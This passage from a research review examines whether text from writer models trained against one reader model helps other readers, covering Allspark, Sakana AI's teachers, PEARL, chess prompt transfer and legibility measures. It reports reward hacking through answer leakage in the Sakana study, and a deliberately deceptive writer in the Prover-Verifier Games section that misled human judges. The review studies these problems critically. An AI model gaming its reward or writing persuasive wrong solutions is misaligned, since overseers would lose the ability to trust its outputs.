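The trained writer raised its training reader's mathematics score by 8.5 points, but its effect on the larger reader, Qwen3-4B, was close to zero. With the writer's help, Qwen3-4B solved one fewer mathematics problem than it did alone and answered two more logic questions correctly. These differences could easily be chance, since the standard error of a score near 80% on 128 questions is about 3.5 points. Qwen3-4B also had almost no room to improve in mathematics.

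An untrained writer lowered the larger reader's mathematics score by 3.9 points, and the solo solver lowered it by 7.1, although the solo solver had helped the small reader. Being good at the problems evidently didn't make a model helpful to a stronger one. Training on a reader's success removed most of the harm, even though the stronger reader had no part in that training. This evidence comes from one training run per method, and Liang and colleagues chose the final checkpoint using the same questions, which favors the trained writer.

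They also trained a much larger writer, Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab. The task was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. An early test on 96 puzzles included an untrained writer for both readers:

| Reader | Alone | With the untrained writer | With the trained writer |
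|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small (training reader) | 60.4% | 60.4% | 70.8% |
| Inkling (held-out reader) | 75.0% | 66.7% | 76.0% |

After the writer was trained, the training reader solved ten more puzzles and the held-out reader, a larger model, solved nine more, so the held-out gap is one puzzle, or about one percentage point. If the four scores were independent, the gap's standard error would be about nine points, so the test could have missed a considerable gap. The held-out reader solved only one more puzzle with the trained writer than alone, because it had solved eight fewer with the untrained writer than alone. A later version of the writer did better. With three attempts per puzzle, Inkling's best score across four effort settings was 81.6% with the writer and 78.1% without it.

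### Readers from other families

The same writer then helped two models from other developers, without further training. Kimi K2.6 solved 11.5 percentage points more of the ARC puzzles with the writer than alone. Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points in its medium reasoning mode and 5.2 in its full mode. Both models have different training and tokens from Inkling, so a code tied to Inkling's tokens could not have produced these gains.

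Liang and colleagues compared the trained writer only with no writer, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the reader reward. An untrained Inkling-Small might also have helped Kimi and Nemotron, since it can solve many of the puzzles itself. Or it might have hurt them, as it did the larger Inkling model, in which case training the writer achieved more than the reported gains suggest.

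The procedure also favored the pair. When the joint reasoning reached its length limit, the software ended it and asked the reader for an answer. A reader working alone got no such prompt, and if it ran out of space before it finished reasoning and began its answer, the attempt counted as wrong. Some of the improvement could therefore come from prompting for answers on attempts that would otherwise have been left unfinished.

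Adding the writer raised the estimated cost per attempt by 21%, even though Kimi and the writer together kept 7.7% fewer tokens than Kimi alone. The cost rose mainly because each model has to process what the other has written.

Readers can pick up a writer's mistakes along with its ideas. In one programming task for the Qwen models, the writer suggested a list of number words with an entry missing. The larger reader, which had solved the task alone, followed the faulty list and produced a program that printed "eighty-nine" for 99.

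### Explanations that other models learn from

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, from Sakana AI, describes a test of whether a reader learns something lasting. A seven-billion-parameter writer trained against one frozen Qwen reader of the same size. The writer then explained about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, and the team fine-tuned other models on the explanations. Those models then had to solve new problems without any text from the writer.

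The comparison was with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, generated and another model cleaned up. The table shows average scores on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model being fine-tuned | Explanations used | Before fine-tuning | With DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | With the trained writer's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
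| Qwen2.5-7B | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The explanations helped a model more than four times the size of the training reader. But the 1.8-point lead in the last row is small, and more than half of it comes from one extra problem solved on AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the smaller model did slightly worse with the trained writer's explanations than with DeepSeek-R1's (34.6 against 36.1). All the models in the table belong to the Qwen family, so the experiment tests transfer to a larger reader but not to an unfamiliar family.

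Selecting explanations by their reward accounts for a good part of the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, the team sampled 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by the reward, and fine-tuned a separate model on the explanations at each rank. Higher-ranked explanations generally produced better models, with a correlation of over 0.89. The top-ranked ones gave 90% of the improvement from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, or roughly two thirds of what the fully trained writer achieved with the 7-billion-parameter model.

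In a clear case of answer leakage from the same study, the writer learned to repeat the solution when the team removed the reward term that favors plausible steps. The training reader then assigned the solution a high probability because the text already contained it, but models fine-tuned on these texts averaged 34.1, five points below their score before fine-tuning. A reader's success with the text in view can therefore rise while the text becomes useless for learning.

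The writer's skill also carried over to a new kind of problem. The team had it explain Countdown puzzles, which were not in its training. In these puzzles, the solver uses arithmetic to make a target number from a few given numbers. A model fine-tuned on the writer's explanations solved more puzzles than one trained on them directly with reinforcement learning.

### A tutor with unfamiliar simulated students

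In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics tutor on conversations with a single student simulator, which tracks the concepts a student has mastered and varies traits such as attention and perseverance. A judge model provided the reward by scoring eight qualities of the conversation, including accuracy, not giving away the answer, and emotional support. The reward did not directly include the student's success, so it was not a reader reward, but the tutor could still have adapted to the habits of that one simulator.

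Chang and colleagues tested for this with simulators from two earlier tutoring projects, MathDial and SocraticLM. The table shows the judge's average scores out of 100.

| Student simulator | Original model | Trained tutor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
| MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |

The average gain with the two unfamiliar simulators was within half a point of the gain with the training simulator, so the tutor's new behavior didn't depend on that particular simulated student. But the scores measure how well the tutor behaved, not how much the students learned. The judge also appears to be the same model that supplied the training reward, since the top row matches that model's scores elsewhere in the paper.

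Changing the grader made more difference. The training judge scored the tutor at 92.9 and GPT-5.1 at 91.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wasn't used in the reward, reversed that order, scoring the tutor at 84.2 and GPT-5.1 at 85.7. In blind comparisons of conversations, experienced teachers also favored GPT-5.1, choosing it 52% of the time and the trained tutor 38%. But they preferred the trained tutor to the original model by 64% to 31%, so the improvement was real even if the training judge scored the tutor too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't fully independent, because its predecessor labeled the training judge's training data.

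A single simulator with many student profiles is also less varied than the set of different student models that Macina and colleagues recommend, because all the profiles run on the same language model.

### Prompts optimized on one model

The chess study mentioned earlier, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested seven optimized prompts on eight models, which allows a broader comparison. Each prompt came from an automatic search for instructions or examples that helped one model solve puzzles.

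Of the 49 transfers to a different model, 31 improved results. Seven of those improvements came from one prompt, which helped all seven models it was transferred to. That prompt came from Jev 1.13, a weak model that chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. Without it, there were 24 improvements, 16 declines and two ties. The gains from Jev's prompt ranged from 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points, or one to 17 more puzzles solved out of 559. The largest gain took DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above its 16.3% average with the best method applied to it directly.

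The prompt that made five other models worse came from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, whose own score rose by an average of 7.6 points under the best method. A large gain on the training reader is therefore not evidence that a text will help other readers.

The team used scores on the same 559 puzzles both to choose each prompt and to measure transfer. This exaggerates the gain on the prompt's own model, and it could also favor prompts that happen to suit those puzzles for any model. The puzzle gains did not clearly carry over to play, since the optimized prompts brought no statistically significant improvement in average move quality when three of the models played short games against the chess program Stockfish.

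*Allspark* and the Sakana AI study trained each writer against a single reader, and each search for a chess prompt also used a single reader. None of these experiments compared the results with those of a writer trained on readers from several model families. They show that text trained on one reader's reward can help unfamiliar readers, but they don't show whether training on an ensemble would help those readers more.

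### Reasoning passed between models

Text can also transfer to new readers without any training for that purpose. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning about a problem to a second model, which had to answer with that reasoning in place of its own. A separate model first removed sentences that stated the answer, so that readers could not copy it.

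The main test used 100 medical calculations, such as working out a clinical score from a patient's notes, and five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Giving models the same reasoning raised how often two of them gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%. On a second set of tasks, in which models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

Much of the agreement on the medical problems was on wrong answers. No source of reasoning brought the five models' average accuracy above 41%. Two models can't both be right more often than that on average, so at least 25 of the 66 percentage points of agreement came from both giving the same wrong answer.

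The effect on accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the reasoning and which model read it. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the medical problems correctly with no reasoning, but only 24% after reading the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That small model's accuracy rose from 10% to 34% when it read reasoning from QwQ-32B. The drop for GPT-OSS-20B resembles the harm that untrained writers did to larger readers in *Allspark*.

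At least three of the five models come from the Qwen family, so some of the agreement may reflect what they have in common. Agreement was also higher when one of the two models being compared had written the reasoning, so the fairest measure of transfer excludes the model that wrote it.

### Combining writers sentence by sentence

Pal and colleagues also tried to make the reasoning less dependent on any one model's habits. Their method builds the text in short steps:

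1. Two writer models propose continuations of at most 15 tokens each.
2. A third model, the evaluator, measures how surprising it finds each candidate, given the problem and the reasoning so far.
3. The method adds the least surprising candidate, and both writers continue from the longer text.
4. The process stops when one of the writers ends its reasoning or the text reaches a length limit.

This method applies best-of-n selection to every sentence, choosing the candidate that is most predictable to the evaluator. It needs no training, and it usually favors conventional expressions over ones that only one model tends to use. But a predictable sentence can still be wrong, and the method doesn't check the answer.

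The combined reasoning increased agreement more than reasoning from single models did, at least when GPT-OSS-20B was the evaluator, but its effect on accuracy was small. With QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B as writers and GPT-OSS-20B as evaluator, the five models averaged 40% accuracy, compared with 37% to 39% when they read reasoning from only one of those three models.

Three of the five readers had helped produce that combined text, so only two were held out. Their average accuracy was 38% with the combined reasoning and about 35% with reasoning from any one of the three contributors. This is a modest sign that combining models helps unfamiliar readers, but a three-point difference on 100 problems could be chance. Only the smaller reader did best with the combined text. The other, OpenThinker-7B, did better with GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning alone (44% against 37%).

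### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to transfer

Pal and colleagues then trained two small models on the medical calculations, rewarding correct answers and using no readers during training. They gave the same five readers each model's reasoning from before and after training.

| Model | Own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.39 |
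| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.46 |

For the Llama model, every measure improved. The DeepSeek model's reasoning made the readers agree more than three times as often, but they were no more accurate than before. A writer rewarded for agreement among readers could therefore look successful without being useful, whereas a reward based on checking the readers' answers would not have increased.

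These results seem to conflict with Sullivan and Koller's finding that reinforcement learning made some models' reasoning harder for others to follow, but the two studies used different comparisons. Pal and colleagues compared each trained model with its own starting point, whereas Sullivan and Koller compared theirs with models that had learned from worked solutions. Reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning easier to follow than it was before, but still harder to follow than the reasoning of a model that learned from worked solutions.

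### How soon a weaker reader can finish the work

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* uses a finer measure than success with the complete text. A weak reader receives only the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and has to finish the problem. The test repeats this with longer and longer parts, and the stronger model's score is the reader's average success across all lengths.

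Suppose a reader succeeds 20% of the time after a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after the whole text, for an average of 50%. With another text, the reader stays at 20% through the first three quarters and reaches 80% only after the whole text, for an average of 35%. The reader ends at 80% with both texts, but could use the steps of only the first.

The study applied this measure to about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. The readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Models that solved more problems tended to write slightly less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came 11th for usefulness to weak readers. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for usefulness,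 so the paper's summary that the best performers rank lowest is too strong.

Longer reasoning scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68, perhaps because it leaves out fewer steps. The ranking stayed similar after correcting for length, so length doesn't explain all of it. The ranking also changed little when the test used only the reasoning written before the correct answer first appeared, so early leaks of the answer were not the main cause.

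The two weak readers ranked the writers in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.90, and a seven-billion-parameter reader from a third developer gave a largely similar ranking. So for ordinary text, a result with one weak reader is a good guide to the result with another. This may not hold after training against one of these readers, since the reward models in *Helping or Herding?* differed mostly on selected text.

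A second task tested whether text that is easy to continue is also easy to check. Weak models judged whether pieces of reasoning were correct. In mathematics, when they flagged reasoning as wrong, they were right more often if it came from a writer with a high usefulness score. The correlation was about 0.9 for Phi-3-Mini, both for errors that another model had planted and for natural ones. On science questions, the relationship disappeared or reversed after correcting for length. The weak models probably lacked the facts to check the claims, however clearly the writer laid out the steps.

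On problems that all 12 models had solved, scores from three reward models were almost uncorrelated with how much the reasoning helped a weak reader, so the scores could not replace this test.

### People as held-out readers

Most of the evidence from people in this area consists of ratings, so the people acted as judges instead of readers.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) is an early exception. A helpful writer model learned to solve grade-school math problems, a deceptive one learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and a weaker model learned to tell the two kinds of solution apart. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful writer's solutions and worse at judging the deceptive writer's. Text trained to persuade a small model can therefore also persuade people, whether it is right or wrong. The paper reports a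 tension between getting answers right and making solutions easy to check. The method relied on known correct answers, and the paper leaves cases with few or no such answers to future work.

Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning about medical calculations. The participants scored how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed, and how confident they were that they had understood. They also ranked the texts from most to least understandable. Reasoning that produced more agreement among models generally received higher ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did.

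This comparison covers only four sources of reasoning, two single models and two combinations. One combination received the highest overall ranking, but the other did little better than GPT-OSS-20B, the lowest-rated source. The participants didn't calculate anything, because many lacked the medical knowledge to do so. Their confidence that they had understood is weak evidence that they did, and Pal and colleagues cite work by Levy and colleagues in which people misread the story behind a model's reasoning.

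In Chang and colleagues' study, teachers also served as judges, comparing tutoring conversations with simulated students. In a separate test, human experts correctly distinguished the simulator's replies from those of real students 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is reassuring that the replies look fairly realistic, but a simulator that writes like a student could still learn from explanations that would confuse a real student.

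Measuring lift takes more planning with people than with models. A frozen model can attempt a problem both with and without the text because it retains nothing between attempts. A person who has read an explanation can't then attempt the problem unaided, so the unaided score has to come from other people or from other problems of similar difficulty.

The test also needs more participants than most of these studies had. Suppose half of the participants read the text and solve a problem 60% of the time, while the other half solve it 50% of the time without help. If each person attempts one problem, a study with 200 people has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily miss this 10-point improvement. About 400 people would reduce the standard error to 5 points. Giving each person several problems reduces the number of people needed, although answers from the same person are not independent.
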